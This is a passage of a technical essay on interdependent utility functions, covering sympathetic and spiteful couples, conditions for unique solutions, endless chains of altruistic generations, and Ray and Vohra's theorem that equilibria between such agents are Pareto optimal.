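A much smaller payoff has the same effect. With 0.01 each, the only solution is about 1.02 for both. Even without payoffs, the unhappy solution requires both totals to be exactly zero. If both start at 0.0001 and we update them in rounds, they go to 0.01, 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56, and approach 1. For positive totals, the original example becomes a linear system if we measure each person's utility by its logarithm. The equations then have weights of 0.5 and no private payoffs, and their only solution is a logarithm of zero for both, which is (1, 1).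 The unhappy solution lies at minus infinity on that scale.

When the dinners are slightly unpleasant, there are again two solutions. With payoffs of −0.1, the totals may both be about 0.79 or both be about 0.01. With payoffs below −0.25 there is no solution, because the formula doesn't cover negative totals.

### Coherence

Ray and Vohra's definition of coherence requires the system to be bounded and to have exactly one solution for every combination of actions. A system is bounded if putting a list of totals into the equations reduces the list's largest absolute value whenever that value is large enough. The functions themselves can grow without limit, as the square root does.

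Neither requirement implies the other. The square-root example is bounded, since it turns an input of 100 into 10 and shrinks every input above 1, but it has two solutions. The linear couple with weights of 2 has exactly one solution, but it turns an input of 100 into about 200 and also increases larger inputs. Pearce's couple with weights and payoffs of 1 fails both requirements.

### A couple whose sympathy levels off

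A more realistic possibility is that Juliet's mood matters a lot to Romeo when she is neither happy nor unhappy, but that there is a limit to how far it can lift or depress him. The hyperbolic tangent, written tanh, has this shape. It is close to its input near zero and levels off at 1 and −1. Suppose that

U_1 = v_1 + 2 tanh(U_2)

U_2 = v_2 + 2 tanh(U_1)

Near zero, each person responds to the other with a weight of about 2, which produced only reversed solutions in the linear model. But here neither can gain or lose more than 2 units through the other. If both have the same private payoff v, their totals must again be equal, and the solutions are as follows.

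| Private payoff v of each | Unhappy solution | Middle solution | Happy solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −2.58 | none | none |
| −0.25 | −2.20 | 0.26 | 1.59 |
| 0 | −1.92 | 0 | 1.92 |
| 0.25 | −1.59 | −0.26 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | −1.10 | −0.67 | 2.47 |
| 0.6 | none | none | 2.58 |

As v rises, the unhappy and middle solutions approach each other. They meet when v is about 0.53, at a total of about −0.88, where the slope of 2 tanh(U) is 1. Above that v, only the happy solution remains. If Juliet's payoff stays at zero and only Romeo's rises, his must reach about 0.98 to remove the unhappy solution.

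Near each solution, the slopes of the two functions act like sympathy weights. At the middle solution for v = 0, both slopes are 2, so this is the reversed solution of the linear couple with weights of 2, and better dinners lower it from 0 to −0.26. At the two outer solutions, both slopes are about 0.17, and better dinners raise both totals. When the linear equations give a loving couple an absurd solution, they may be describing only the middle of a curve that has two sensible solutions at its ends.

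In the linear model, a couple could have several solutions only if the product of their weights was exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. Here, three solutions exist over a whole range of payoffs, and small changes to the functions would not remove them. Ray and Vohra make the same point about coherence in general, that both coherence and its absence can persist under small changes to the equations.

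### Conditions for existence and uniqueness

The strongest of the usual conditions is that the system is a contraction, which means that there is a fixed number k below 1 such that if nobody's total changes by more than d, nobody's response changes by more than kd. A contraction has exactly one solution, and updating converges to it from any start, with the largest error falling to at most k times its previous size in each round. If we replace the 2 in front of tanh with 0.8, no slope exceeds 0.8, so the couple has exactly one solution for every pair of private payoffs.

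A contraction is also bounded, so it is coherent. To check whether a larger group's system is a contraction, we can put the largest absolute value of each slope into a matrix and apply the linear tests to it. If the matrix's spectral radius is below 1, the system is a contraction in suitable units. Pearce's conditions, which Ray and Vohra describe as a Hawkins-Simon condition on the slopes, apply this test to people who sympathize with each other.

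Ray and Vohra give an example in which sympathy may change sign. Each person invests in their own life, and the return depends partly on the average happiness of a reference group, which may inspire or discourage them. Ray and Vohra suggest a contraction as one way to ensure coherence. It is enough that a one-unit change in average happiness never raises or lowers anyone's utility by more than, say, 0.9 units. This works for a group of any size, because an average can't change by more than the largest change among its members.

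Many systems have a unique solution without being contractions. The saturating couple with payoffs of 0.6 is one, since its slopes reach 2.

If the functions are continuous and bounded, at least one solution exists, but there may be more. For the saturating couple, each total must lie between v − 2 and v + 2, and the equations map any pair of totals in that range to a pair in the same range. Because the equations are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that they leave at least one pair unchanged, and that pair is a solution. Continuous systems that are bounded only in Ray and Vohra's weaker sense also have a solution, because a large enough range again maps into itself.

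Bounded functions may have no solution if they aren't continuous. Suppose Juliet's total equals Romeo's, but is limited to between −1 and 1, while his is −1 if hers is above zero and 1 otherwise. If his total is 1, so is hers, but then his must be −1. If his is −1, so is hers, but then his must be 1. No pair of totals satisfies both functions. If his total fell steeply but without a jump as hers rose, there would be a solution somewhere on the slope.

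If nobody's utility ever decreases as someone else's rises, and some range of totals maps into itself, then a theorem of Tarski's gives a least and a greatest solution, even without continuity. In any solution, each person is at least as happy as in the least one and at most as happy as in the greatest.

If the functions are also continuous, we can find the highest and lowest solutions by updating from the two ends of the range. With payoffs of 0.5, the saturating couple moves down to 2.47 if both start at 2.5, and up to −1.10 if both start at −1.5. These differ, so there is more than one solution. With payoffs of 0.6, both runs end at 2.58, so that is the only solution. The run from below starts at −1.4, is still below zero after ten rounds, and reaches 2.5 by the fourteenth. It slows down near where the unhappy solution existed at slightly lower payoffs.

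The remaining condition guarantees that there is at most one solution, but not that one exists. Heifetz and colleagues put the slopes at each list of totals into a matrix J and require I − J to be a P-matrix at every list. A theorem by Gale and Nikaido then rules out a second solution. For a couple, the condition is that the product of the two slopes is below 1 everywhere. If we follow a change in Romeo's total through Juliet and back to him, the change that returns is always smaller than the original or has the opposite sign. Two different solutions would require a change that returns with the same size and sign, so there can't be more than one.

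It may never agree at all. Suppose that

U_1 = ln(1 + e^(U_2))

U_2 = ln(1 + e^(U_1))

Both slopes are between 0 and 1 everywhere, so the P-matrix condition holds. But a solution would require each person to be happier than the other, which is impossible. If both start at zero, each total is ln(n + 1) after n rounds of updating. The totals grow without bound, but slowly, reaching only 6.9 after a thousand rounds. The slopes approach 1 as the totals grow, so no single k below 1 bounds them all and the system is not a contraction.

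This is also Pearce's example on another scale. If we write W for e^U, the equations become W_1 = 1 + W_2 and W_2 = 1 + W_1. On that scale both slopes are 1, so the P-matrix condition fails, although the feelings are the same. The product of the slopes around a loop doesn't depend on how we measure anyone's utility at a solution, but it can depend on that elsewhere.

A continuous system that is bounded in Ray and Vohra's sense and meets the P-matrix condition has exactly one solution. So does every subgroup when we hold the outsiders' utilities fixed, because both conditions carry over to subgroups. A unique solution for the whole group does not by itself guarantee one for each subgroup. Ray and Vohra construct a system of three people that has exactly one solution for every combination of actions. But for one combination, if we fix the first person's utility at 0.95, the other two people's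 equations have three solutions. In two of these, the second person's utility is above 0.6. The first person's equation would then give less than 0.95, so neither is a solution for all three people.

### What decides between the solutions

When there are several solutions, the equations alone don't determine which one describes the couple. We also need to know something about how the couple reached their current state.

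Suppose the saturating couple are at the unhappy solution with payoffs of zero. If their dinners improve until each is worth 0.5, updating takes them only from −1.92 to −1.10. If the dinners then improve to 0.6, they rise to 2.58. When the payoffs return to zero, the couple stay happy, at 1.92, and the payoffs would have to fall below about −0.53 to make them unhappy again. Their mood at a payoff of zero therefore depends on their earlier payoffs. If both start at the same total, they end up at the happy solution from any total above the middle solution and at the unhappy one from any total below it.

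If they start in different moods, the order in which they react can affect the outcome. Suppose both payoffs are zero, and Romeo starts at 3 and Juliet at −2. If she reacts first, his good mood lifts her to 1.99, and both end up happy. If he reacts first, her bad mood brings him down to −1.93, and both end up unhappy. If both react fully and simultaneously, they swap moods every round and never settle. If both adjust in small steps, they end up happy, because his total is further from zero than hers.

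In the linear case with a spectral radius below 1, the choice of starting point made no difference to the limit. Jamison's definition of utility avoids the choice by always starting from the private payoffs. For this couple, it selects the happy solution when their common payoff is above zero and the unhappy one when it is below. But raising the payoff from −0.01 to 0.01 then raises each total by almost 4 units. At exactly zero, the updating stays at the middle solution, though even the smallest shared disturbance would move the couple away from it.

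Two people who love each other both prefer the greatest solution, but that doesn't ensure they will reach it. Acting on this preference would require them to choose their moods together, and the equations treat moods as responses rather than choices.

Enemies disagree about which solution is best. Ray and Vohra mention that intense antipathy can produce solutions in which the two people fare differently. This happens to the saturating couple if we put a minus sign in front of each 2. With payoffs of zero, the solutions are then (0, 0), (1.92, −1.92) and (−1.92, 1.92). In the last two, one person is cheerful because the other is miserable, and the equations don't determine which person is which. Better dinners are also less effective at removing the extra solutions than they were for lovers, since equal payoffs have to be above about 2.3 before the unequal solutions disappear.

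### A defect or a feature of moods

Having several solutions is a problem if total utility is meant to measure what people prefer. Suppose Romeo and Juliet each get 0.25 from one restaurant and 0.5 from another. If they would be happy at both, they prefer the second, with totals of 2.47 against 2.20. If they would be happy at the first and unhappy at the second, they prefer the first, with totals of 2.20 against −1.10. So they have no definite ranking of the restaurants until we specify their mood at each. The phrase "preference indeterminacy" fits this situation. It comes from the title of an unpublished 2001 paper by Bramoullé, "Interdependent utilities, preference indeterminacy, and social networks", which *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* lists in its references.

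The conditions that Pearce, Hori and Kanaya, and Bergstrom impose exclude such cases. Ray and Vohra also assume a unique solution, because analyzing a game requires a single payoff for each person at every combination of actions. But they don't reject the other cases outright.

Vásquez and Weretka assume less. They keep utilities bounded, which rules out explosions but allows several solutions. In a 2018 draft, Ray and Vohra credit them with discussing what happens when coherence fails. Vásquez and Weretka propose their own solution concept for games between empathetic players, and show that equilibria always exist and that their number is finite except in special cases. They also examine games between friends, whose utilities rise with each other's, and games between enemies, whose utilities fall as the other's rise.

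If total utility describes moods that people catch from each other, there is no reason to expect only one solution. The saturating model has three consequences we could look for: couples in the same circumstances could be in very different moods, a gradual improvement in circumstances could have little effect and then a sudden large one, and a mood could outlast the circumstances that produced it. The last would be the most informative to observe, because a difference in mood between couples who seem to live alike may come from unseen differences in their private payoffs. With constant weights below the limit, none of the three can happen once the rounds have settled.

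The square-root example is weaker support for this view, since its unhappy solution disappears with the slightest pleasure from anything else. The saturating model's unhappy solution can survive small pleasures, but a couple can have several solutions only if their feelings for each other are strong enough that the product of their slopes reaches 1 somewhere. The model assumes feelings of this strength by using tanh multiplied by 2, a function that isn't based on measurements.

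In larger groups, much weaker sympathy can produce several solutions. Suppose ten people have private payoffs of zero, and each person's total utility is the sum of 0.2 tanh(U_j) over the other nine. No slope is above 0.2, and any two of these people alone would have only the solution (0, 0). All ten together have three solutions, with everyone at −1.68, at 0 or at 1.68.

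## Endless chains of agents

Every group so far has been finite, but a family may have no last member. A mother's total utility may depend on her daughter's, which depends on the granddaughter's, and so on for as long as there are descendants. Millner (2016) points out that such preferences must be disentangled into weights on streams of utility before anyone can use them.

In the chain of grandmother, daughter and child, we started with the child, who cared about neither of the others, and worked back. We can't do this with an endless chain because it has no last agent.

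### Caring only about the next generation

Suppose each generation consists of one woman, and each gives her daughter's total utility a positive weight of a:

U_t = v_t + a U_(t+1)

The weight matrix now has infinitely many rows, so it has no determinant in the usual sense. The determinants of its finite blocks don't help either. A finite chain contains no loops, so each determinant is 1 whatever a is.

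We can still substitute each daughter's equation into her mother's. After n steps this gives

U_t = v_t + a v_(t+1) + … + a^(n−1) v_(t+n−1) + a^n U_(t+n)

In a finite chain the last term eventually disappears, because the last woman has no daughter. Here it is always present. If it shrinks to zero as n grows, what remains is the sum of the rounds of sympathy:

U_t = v_t + a v_(t+1) + a² v_(t+2) + …

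The weights on later dinners are geometric, with each *a* times the one before. If *a* is 0.5 and every dinner is worth 1, everyone's total is 2.

But the last term doesn't have to shrink. The list a^(−t) satisfies U_t = a U_(t+1), so we can add any multiple of it to a solution and get another solution. With a = 0.5, we can make the first woman 2 units happier, her daughter 4, her granddaughter 8, and so on, because each woman's extra happiness is half of her daughter's. These additions require no change in anyone's dinner, and would be consistent even if nobody had dinner. Negative multiples work too, so the whole line could be miserable only because each daughter is twice as miserable as her mother. An endless line of perfect altruists with weights of 0.5 therefore has infinitely many solutions, while two such altruists have only one, with zero utility for both.

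If a is below 1, these additions grow without limit from one generation to the next, so requiring everyone's utility to stay within some fixed bound leaves the geometric sum as the only solution. The equations don't imply this requirement. One argument for it is that if everyone starts from her private payoff and those payoffs are bounded, the rounds of sympathy never produce the additions. But a line that starts with the additions keeps them in every round, so the starting point can matter even when a is small.

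A fixed bound is also stricter than necessary. If dinners improve by 10 percent each generation and a is 0.5, the geometric sum gives each woman about 2.2 times her own payoff. These totals are sensible, but a fixed bound excludes them because they grow forever. Requiring only that a^n U_(t+n) shrink to zero as n grows keeps them and still removes the additions.

When a is 1 or more, requiring the totals to be bounded no longer rules out the additions. With a = 1, adding ten units to everyone's total gives another solution. With a = 2, the additions halve every generation, so they stay bounded in a line that has a first woman. If every dinner is worth 1, the first woman's total can be any number, and her descendants' totals approach −1.

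For a finite group, we multiplied both sides of (I − A)U = v by the inverse of I − A. The additions also show why this can fail for an endless chain. When a = 0.5, the table B with 1 on the diagonal and 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on to its right is an inverse of I − A. Let x be the list 2, 4, 8, …. Then (B(I − A))x = Ix = x, but B((I − A)x) = B0 = 0, so with infinite tables, the order in which we group the multiplications can change the answer. The inverse also may not be unique. Adding x to any column of B gives another table C with (I − A)C = I, because (I − A)x = 0.

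### Caring about parents and children

Now suppose each woman also gives her mother's total utility a weight of b:

U_t = v_t + a U_(t+1) + b U_(t−1)

This is the two-sided altruism of Kimball, who was the first to solve the system for utilities over what each generation consumes. To derive the solution, we let the line run endlessly in both directions and give one woman, in generation 0, a dinner worth 1, while everyone else gets nothing. Every other generation then satisfies U_t = a U_(t+1) + b U_(t−1). If we try the list r^t, we find that r must solve

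a r² − r + b = 0

which gives

r = (1 ± √(1 − 4ab)) / (2a)

With a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the two values are about 0.219 and 2.281. The effects of the dinner should fade with distance in both directions. For later generations we therefore use the smaller value, so each daughter gains 0.219 times as much as her mother. For earlier generations we use the larger, so each mother gains 1/2.281, or 0.438, times as much as her daughter. The woman with the dinner has a total of

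U_0 = 1 + 0.4(0.219 U_0) + 0.2(0.438 U_0)

which is about 1.213.

Since all generations are alike, the same numbers tell us how any woman weighs the dinners of her family.

| Whose dinner | Weight in her total utility |
|---|---|
| Grandmother's | 0.058 |
| Mother's | 0.266 |
| Her own | 1.213 |
| Daughter's | 0.532 |
| Granddaughter's | 0.233 |
| Great-granddaughter's | 0.102 |

In general, with p for the factor per step forward and q for the factor per step backward,

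U_t = (v_t + p v_(t+1) + p² v_(t+2) + … + q v_(t−1) + q² v_(t−2) + …) / √(1 − 4ab)

p = (1 − √(1 − 4ab)) / (2b)

q = (1 − √(1 − 4ab)) / (2a)

The ratio of p to q is always a/b, so a woman who cares twice as much about her daughter's happiness as her mother's also has a forward factor twice as large as her backward factor. The weights in the example add up to 2.5, so each woman's utility is 2.5 if every dinner is worth 1. This is consistent because 2.5 = 1 + 0.6 × 2.5. Kimball and Bergstrom both find weights of this form, which reduce to powers of p and q if we scale each woman's utility so that her own dinner has a weight of 1.

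A woman's effective weight on her daughter's dinner is 0.438, slightly more than the 0.4 she gives to her daughter's happiness. The daughter's pleasure makes her own descendants happier, which makes the daughter happier still, and her mother enjoys that too.

She also cares about dinners her grandmother ate long ago. Because the terms are added together, those dinners don't affect how she ranks the possible futures of her descendants. This is convenient, but it means the model can't describe a woman who thinks it shameful to leave her daughter less than her own mother left her.

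### What each condition does

The solution requires 4ab to be below 1, and its weights have a finite sum only if a + b is also below 1. The first condition concerns happiness that returns to the person it came from. It can return in two steps through her daughter or through her mother, and each route multiplies it by ab. There are six routes of four steps and twenty of six steps, and the number of routes grows almost fourfold with every two further steps. Together they give her own weight:

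1 + 2ab + 6(ab)² + 20(ab)³ + … = 1/√(1 − 4ab)

This sum is finite only if 4ab is below 1. For a finite line of n generations, the spectral radius is 2√(ab) cos(π/(n + 1)), which is below 1 for every n if 4ab is below 1. If 4ab is above 1, a short line may pass the finite tests while a longer one fails. For example, with weights of 0.6 in both directions, four generations pass but five don't.

The other condition, that a + b is below 1, concerns the whole line at once. If everyone becomes one unit happier, each person's response is a + b. When a + b is below 1, the expression a r² − r + b is negative at r = 1, so 1 lies between the two values of r, and both p and q are smaller than 1. The condition also guarantees that 4ab is below 1, since 4ab is never more than (a + b)², but 4ab can be below 1 even when a + b is not.

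With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, 4ab is 0.72 but a + b is 1.1. The formula then gives p = 1.177, so a woman weighs her daughter's dinner more than her own, her granddaughter's more than her daughter's, and so on. Her total is finite if only a few generations eat, but infinite if every dinner is worth 1.

Any line that ends still has a sensible solution. The table shows the first woman's total when every dinner is worth 1.

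| Generations in the line | First woman's total, a = 0.4 and b = 0.2 | First woman's total, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.95 | 28 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 173 |
| 40 | 1.95 | about 4,700 |

In the second column, the total is almost the same whether we stop after ten generations or never stop. In the third, the total depends almost entirely on where the line ends, and it has no limit as the line gets longer.

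Requiring bounded utilities doesn't solve the problem for this family. If the line has a first woman but no last one, there are infinitely many bounded solutions, and in all of them the totals of distant generations approach −10. If the line is endless in both directions, there is exactly one bounded solution, and everyone's total is −10. In that solution, giving one woman a better dinner doesn't change her own total or her ancestors', but it lowers her daughter's by 1.1 units. A unique bounded solution can therefore be as absurd as the solution for a couple with weights of 2.

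### Bergstrom's condition

Kimball assumes that all generations have the same two weights. Bergstrom allows any table of benevolent weights, so generations may differ and may care about distant relatives. His 1999 article shows that the theory of dominant diagonals for finite groups extends satisfactorily to tables with an infinite list of rows.

Shinotsuka (2001), in *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context*, restates the condition. There must be a bounded list of positive numbers d_1, d_2 and so on such that the gaps

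d_t − (a_t1 d_1 + a_t2 d_2 + …)

all exceed some fixed positive number. If so, every bounded list of private payoffs has exactly one bounded solution, and nobody's better dinner lowers anyone's total. As with the finite test, the numbers d_t serve as units of happiness. We can also read them as total utilities: the condition asks whether bounded totals could arise when everyone's dinner is worth at least some fixed positive amount. In Kimball's case, it holds exactly when a + b is below 1.

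The condition has two parts that the finite test doesn't need. One is that the gaps must not shrink towards zero. Suppose each woman cares only about her daughter, and the weights from the first generation on are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, staying below 1 but approaching it quickly. The additions 1, 4/3, 3/2, 8/5, … then satisfy the equations with no dinners. They never exceed 2, so requiring bounded utilities doesn't rule them out. Setting every d_t to 1 makes all the gaps positive, but they shrink to zero, and no other bounded choice of d_t avoids this.

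The numbers d_t must also be bounded. Suppose each woman cares only about her mother, with a weight of 2, and the line has a first woman. We can calculate everyone's total in order, starting with her, so the solution is unique. But if every dinner is worth 1, the totals are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. With d_t = 4^t the gaps are all large, but the numbers d_t grow without limit, as do the totals.

Individual weights can still be above 1. If women in alternate generations give their daughters' utilities weights of 2 and 0.3, we can assign these women the numbers 2.5 and 1. Each woman's number then exceeds her weight times her daughter's number, by 0.5 and 0.25 respectively. If each woman's dinner is worth 1, their total utilities alternate between 7.5 and 3.25.

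Shinotsuka treats the infinite table as an operation on bounded lists of utilities, whereas Bergstrom treats it as a limit of finite tables. Both approaches give the same inverse when the condition holds. A line with a first woman, where a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, shows the difference. As the finite lines get longer, each entry in their inverses approaches a definite number, but the table of these limits doesn't turn every bounded list of dinners into finite totals.

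### Caring about all later generations

A grandmother may care about her granddaughter both directly and through her daughter. *Utility functionals with nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism* (Hori, 1992) studies altruism that extends to many generations. *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2017) derives from axioms a theory in which each generation cares directly about the total utility of all future generations.

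A simple linear example shows how direct and indirect concern combine. Suppose each woman gives her daughter's total a weight of 0.3, her granddaughter's 0.09, her great-granddaughter's 0.027, and so on. These weights add up to about 0.43, so Bergstrom's condition holds. The granddaughter's dinner receives 0.09 directly and another 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 through the daughter, which makes 0.18. Continuing in the same way, the weights on the dinners are

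1, 0.3, 0.18, 0.108, …

The first step multiplies the weight a mother gives her descendants by 0.3 and every later step multiplies it by 0.6, so her daughter may not want to carry out her plans. When each woman cares only about her daughter, every step has the same factor.

People in the same generation may also differ in how much they care about the future. Millner finds that if they respect the preferences of their descendants, they must all agree on long-run discount rates for utility. For example, suppose each generation contains a patient and an impatient person, each with a private payoff of 1. The patient one gives a weight of 0.4 to the total utility of each person in the next generation, and the impatient one gives a weight of 0.2 to each. The patient person's total utility then includes 1 from her own payoff and 0.8, 0.48 and 0.288 from the combined payoffs of each of the next three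 generations. For the impatient person, the corresponding figures are 1, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144. The two discount the next generation differently, but after that each figure is 0.6 times the one before for both of them. Each cares about descendants of both kinds, so the same mixture of patience and impatience determines how both discount the distant future.

### Endless chains with nonlinear sympathy

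Hori and Kanaya (1989) study two-sided altruism without assuming that utility is a private payoff plus a sympathy term. Each generation's utility is a function V(U_(t−1), c_t, U_(t+1)) of its own consumption c_t and the utilities of the generations before and after it. Bergstrom extends both this work and Kimball's, but his dominant-diagonal condition applies to linear systems.

Shinotsuka allows both nonlinear sympathy and concern for every other generation, in a line that starts with generation 1. He proves two results for benevolent people. At least one solution exists, by Tarski's theorem, if other people's happiness can raise or lower each person's utility only within fixed limits. To get exactly one bounded solution, he assumes continuity, a common bound on how happy consumption alone can make anyone, and a contraction with the same factor below 1 for all generations. In linear chains,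 the condition corresponding to the contraction is that a + b is below 1.

The first result leaves room for many solutions, even in a chain with no loops. Suppose each woman has a private payoff of zero and responds to her daughter through the saturating curve we used for couples:

U_t = 2 tanh(U_(t+1))

If the line ends, the last woman's total is zero, and so is everyone else's. If it never ends, the first woman's total can be any number from −1.92 to 1.92. If her total is 1, her daughter's must be 0.55, her granddaughter's 0.28 and her great-granddaughter's 0.14, falling towards zero but never reaching it. Requiring bounded utilities removed the additions in the linear chain with a below 1, but it removes none of these solutions because they are all bounded.

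## Choices in games between agents who care about each other's utility

So far Romeo and Juliet have mostly taken their dinners as given. Suppose now that each agent chooses its own action, x_i, in the equations that we used for nonlinear sympathy:

U_i = f_i(x_i, U_−i)

If these equations have exactly one solution for every combination of actions, each combination gives every agent one number. These numbers are the payoffs of an ordinary game, which we can analyze without returning to the equations. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. A combination is Pareto optimal if no other combination makes some agent better off and no agent worse off.

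Suppose Romeo and his enemy Tybalt each decide whether to cook at home. Dinner is worth 6 to the person who cooks it, going without is worth 0, and each man gives the other's total utility a weight of −0.5. The table lists Romeo's total utility first.

| | Tybalt cooks | Tybalt doesn't cook |
|---|---|---|
| Romeo cooks | 4, 4 | 8, −4 |
| Romeo doesn't cook | −4, 8 | 0, 0 |

Each does better by cooking, whatever the other does, so both cook in the only equilibrium. This outcome is also Pareto optimal, although each would be happier if the other went hungry.

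The same thing happens in every linear system that meets the P-matrix condition. Romeo's action changes only his own private payoff, and a higher private payoff raises his total utility, so he chooses the action that is best for him privately. In such a game, love and hatred therefore affect how happy people are but not what they do.

### Ray and Vohra's theorem

Ray and Vohra prove a much more general result. Suppose that agents affect each other only through their total utilities, and that each agent's total varies continuously with the others' totals. Suppose also that the system is coherent, meaning that it is bounded and has exactly one solution for every combination of actions, and that every subgroup is coherent when we hold the outsiders' totals fixed. Then every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal. The agents may love or hate each other, and one agent's love may turn into hatred as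 the other gets happier. The theorem does not restrict the actions themselves, but proving that an equilibrium exists requires some further assumptions.

When people's choices affect others, economists usually expect that people who are free to do as they like may all end up worse off than they need to be. Amartya Sen used this expectation in 1970 to argue against libertarianism. His objection fails under the conditions of Ray and Vohra's theorem, but they do not claim that these conditions are common.

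If nobody bears ill will, one list of totals is best for everyone at once. This is because, for any two combinations of actions, if each person takes their action from the combination they prefer, everyone ends up at least as happy as in either one. By the theorem, every equilibrium gives people these best totals. With hatred, there can be many Pareto optimal outcomes, and some are not equilibria. For example, if Romeo cooks and Tybalt doesn't, nobody can make Tybalt happier without making Romeo less happy, but this is not an equilibrium because Tybalt would rather cook.

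### A lemma about short-sighted choices

The proof begins with people who look only one step ahead. Suppose Romeo considers a new action and assumes that everyone else's total utility will stay the same. He is usually wrong, because his own total will change and that will change theirs. But by the lemma, he is still right about whether the action raises his total utility, because it does so exactly when it would with everyone else's totals fixed.

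If neither Romeo nor Tybalt cooks, for example, both totals are 0. Romeo expects dinner to raise his total to 6, but it rises to 8 because his dinner makes Tybalt miserable. He underestimates the gain but is right that it is positive.

To prove the lemma, suppose we set Romeo's total at an arbitrary level t and let everyone else's totals adjust to be consistent with it. Let R(t) be the result of putting their totals and Romeo's new action into his equation. His true total after the change is the only t for which R(t) = t.

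When t is Romeo's present total, the others' totals also stay the same, because their actions haven't changed, so R(t) is the total a short-sighted Romeo expects. Suppose this is more than he has now. Boundedness makes R(t) smaller than t when t is very large, and R is continuous, so R(t) must equal t somewhere above his present total. That level is his true new total, so he gains. If R(t) is no higher than his present total, the same argument in the other direction shows that he doesn't gain.

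### From the lemma to the theorem

Suppose Romeo and Juliet are in an equilibrium, but another pair of actions, the tempting pair, would make both happier. Neither gains by switching alone to their action in the tempting pair. By the lemma, Romeo also wouldn't gain from this switch if we held Juliet's total utility at its equilibrium level, and the same is true for her.

Suppose the two love each other and both switch to the tempting pair. We then update their totals in rounds, starting from the equilibrium totals. The first round makes neither of them happier, so neither gives the other a reason to be happier in the next round, and the totals can only fall or stay the same. Because the totals are bounded, they converge to a solution in which neither is happier than in the equilibrium. But we assumed the tempting pair has a solution in which both are happier. It would then have two solutions,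 which coherence rules out.

This argument works for any number of benevolent people. With hatred the rounds may not settle, so for two players Ray and Vohra use a graph of both equations for the tempting pair, with Romeo's total on the horizontal axis and Juliet's on the vertical axis. The two curves cross above and to the right of the equilibrium point. At the height of that point, Romeo's curve passes through it or to its left, because his tempting action doesn't seem to benefit him. Juliet's curve passes through it or below it. Boundedness means that his curve, followed far enough down, lies below hers, and that hers, followed far enough to the left, lies to the left of his. Continuous curves in these positions must cross a second time, at a point where at least one of Romeo and Juliet is no happier than in the equilibrium, so the tempting pair would again have two solutions.

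When three or more people have mixed feelings about each other, a second solution for the whole group need not exist. The proof instead works by fixing some people's totals at their equilibrium levels and checking for the same contradiction among the rest, repeating this until one person is left. Each step relies on a smaller group, so the theorem requires coherence for subgroups.

If actions can vary by small amounts, a simpler but incomplete argument also suggests the result. When a person has chosen their best action, a small change to it hardly alters their total utility. Other people care only about that total, so the change hardly affects them either. Ray and Vohra compare this with the first welfare theorem, under which competitive markets are efficient because prices make people pay for what their consumption costs others. These games have no such prices, but they are hardly needed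 near an equilibrium, because small changes in one person's action barely affect anyone else.

### Hatfield, McCoy and the prisoner's dilemma

Bergstrom gave Ray and Vohra an example that shows what boundedness contributes. Hatfield and McCoy both enjoy whiskey, of which each can drink up to one unit, and each gives the other's total a weight of −2. The only solution for Hatfield is

U_H = −(1/3)x_H + (2/3)x_M

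where x_H and x_M are the amounts they drink. This is the reversed solution that we found for two people with weights of −2. A drink would make the drinker less happy, so neither man drinks, and both totals are 0. If both drank a full unit, both totals would be one third, so the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal. The lemma fails too. With McCoy's total fixed at 0, Hatfield would expect a drink to bring him to 1, but in the solution it brings him to −1/3.

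This feud is a prisoner's dilemma in which drinking counts as cooperating. If we multiply every total by 3 and then add 2, both men get 3 when both drink and 2 when neither does. When only one drinks, he gets 1 and the other gets 4. Ray and Vohra start from a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs and rewrite it as mutual hatred. In their version, a player's total is 9 − 2U if he cooperates and 6 − 2U if he defects, where U is the other player's total.

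The paper keeps this system bounded by cutting off the two formulas. A cooperator's total jumps from 0 to 4.5 if the other player's total exceeds 4.5, and a defector's jumps from 0 to 3 if the other player's exceeds 3. Every combination of actions then has exactly one solution, and the system is coherent, but the jumps violate the continuity assumption. Both players still defect, although both would be better off cooperating.

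Ray and Vohra also show that we can rewrite almost any game with continuous payoffs as one in which players respond continuously to each other's utilities. This works if every change in other people's actions that affects one player also affects at least one of the others. But if the game has an inefficient equilibrium, every such rewriting fails to be coherent, for the whole group or for some subgroup. So the theorem shows that a prisoner's dilemma can't arise purely from well-behaved feelings about each other's happiness, but it doesn't imply that such dilemmas are rare. In the usual story, a prisoner suffers because of what the other prisoner does, regardless of how the other feels about it.

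The earlier three-person system, in which the whole group always has one solution but a subgroup has three, shows why coherence of the whole group is not enough to prevent an equilibrium that all three people would like to leave. In that equilibrium, their totals are 0.95, 0.5 and about 0.26. If the first two people both changed their actions, all three would have totals of 1. But if only the first changes, that person's total falls to about 0.38, and if only the second changes, that person's total also falls.

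### Strong love met by strong hatred

Heifetz and colleagues replace boundedness with the P-matrix condition and assume that utilities vary smoothly. Each person in their model takes other people's happiness as given and chooses the best action, so nobody has to solve everyone's utility equations. In equilibrium, people's beliefs about each other's happiness are correct. The paper proves that every such equilibrium is Pareto optimal, even if the equations have no solution for some other combinations of actions.

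This covers Romeo and Juliet when his weight on her is 3 and hers on him is −2, a case that boundedness excludes in any units. Juliet's private payoff equals her total plus twice his, so it would rise if a change of actions raised one total without lowering the other. But in equilibrium her private payoff is already as high as she can make it, and Romeo's actions can't change it, so no such change is possible. For larger groups with linear feelings, Heifetz and colleagues use a general property of P-matrices: whenever somebody's total rises and nobody's falls, at least one person's private payoff must rise.

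The condition does not guarantee an equilibrium. The 2026 revision by Heifetz and colleagues gives an example of a loving couple whose equations have a solution for every pair of actions except the pair that is best for both. Since that is the only pair they would both choose, the couple has no equilibrium.

Actions may also change how people feel about each other. In another of their examples, each person chooses a number between −1 and 1 and gives the other's total utility a weight of half that number. A positive choice therefore makes the chooser sympathetic, and a negative one makes the chooser spiteful. Private payoffs are the same for x and −x. In the only equilibrium, both choose about 0.75 and each has a total utility of about 0.39. If both had to choose negative numbers, they would choose about −0.68 and each have a total utility of about 0.19.

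Heifetz and colleagues also find that each person's equilibrium action is locally dominant, meaning it remains the best choice when others change their actions slightly. In the linear case, it is the best choice whatever others do. This makes the efficiency result less surprising, because people in such games have little need to guess what others will do.

### Gifts, markets and cakes

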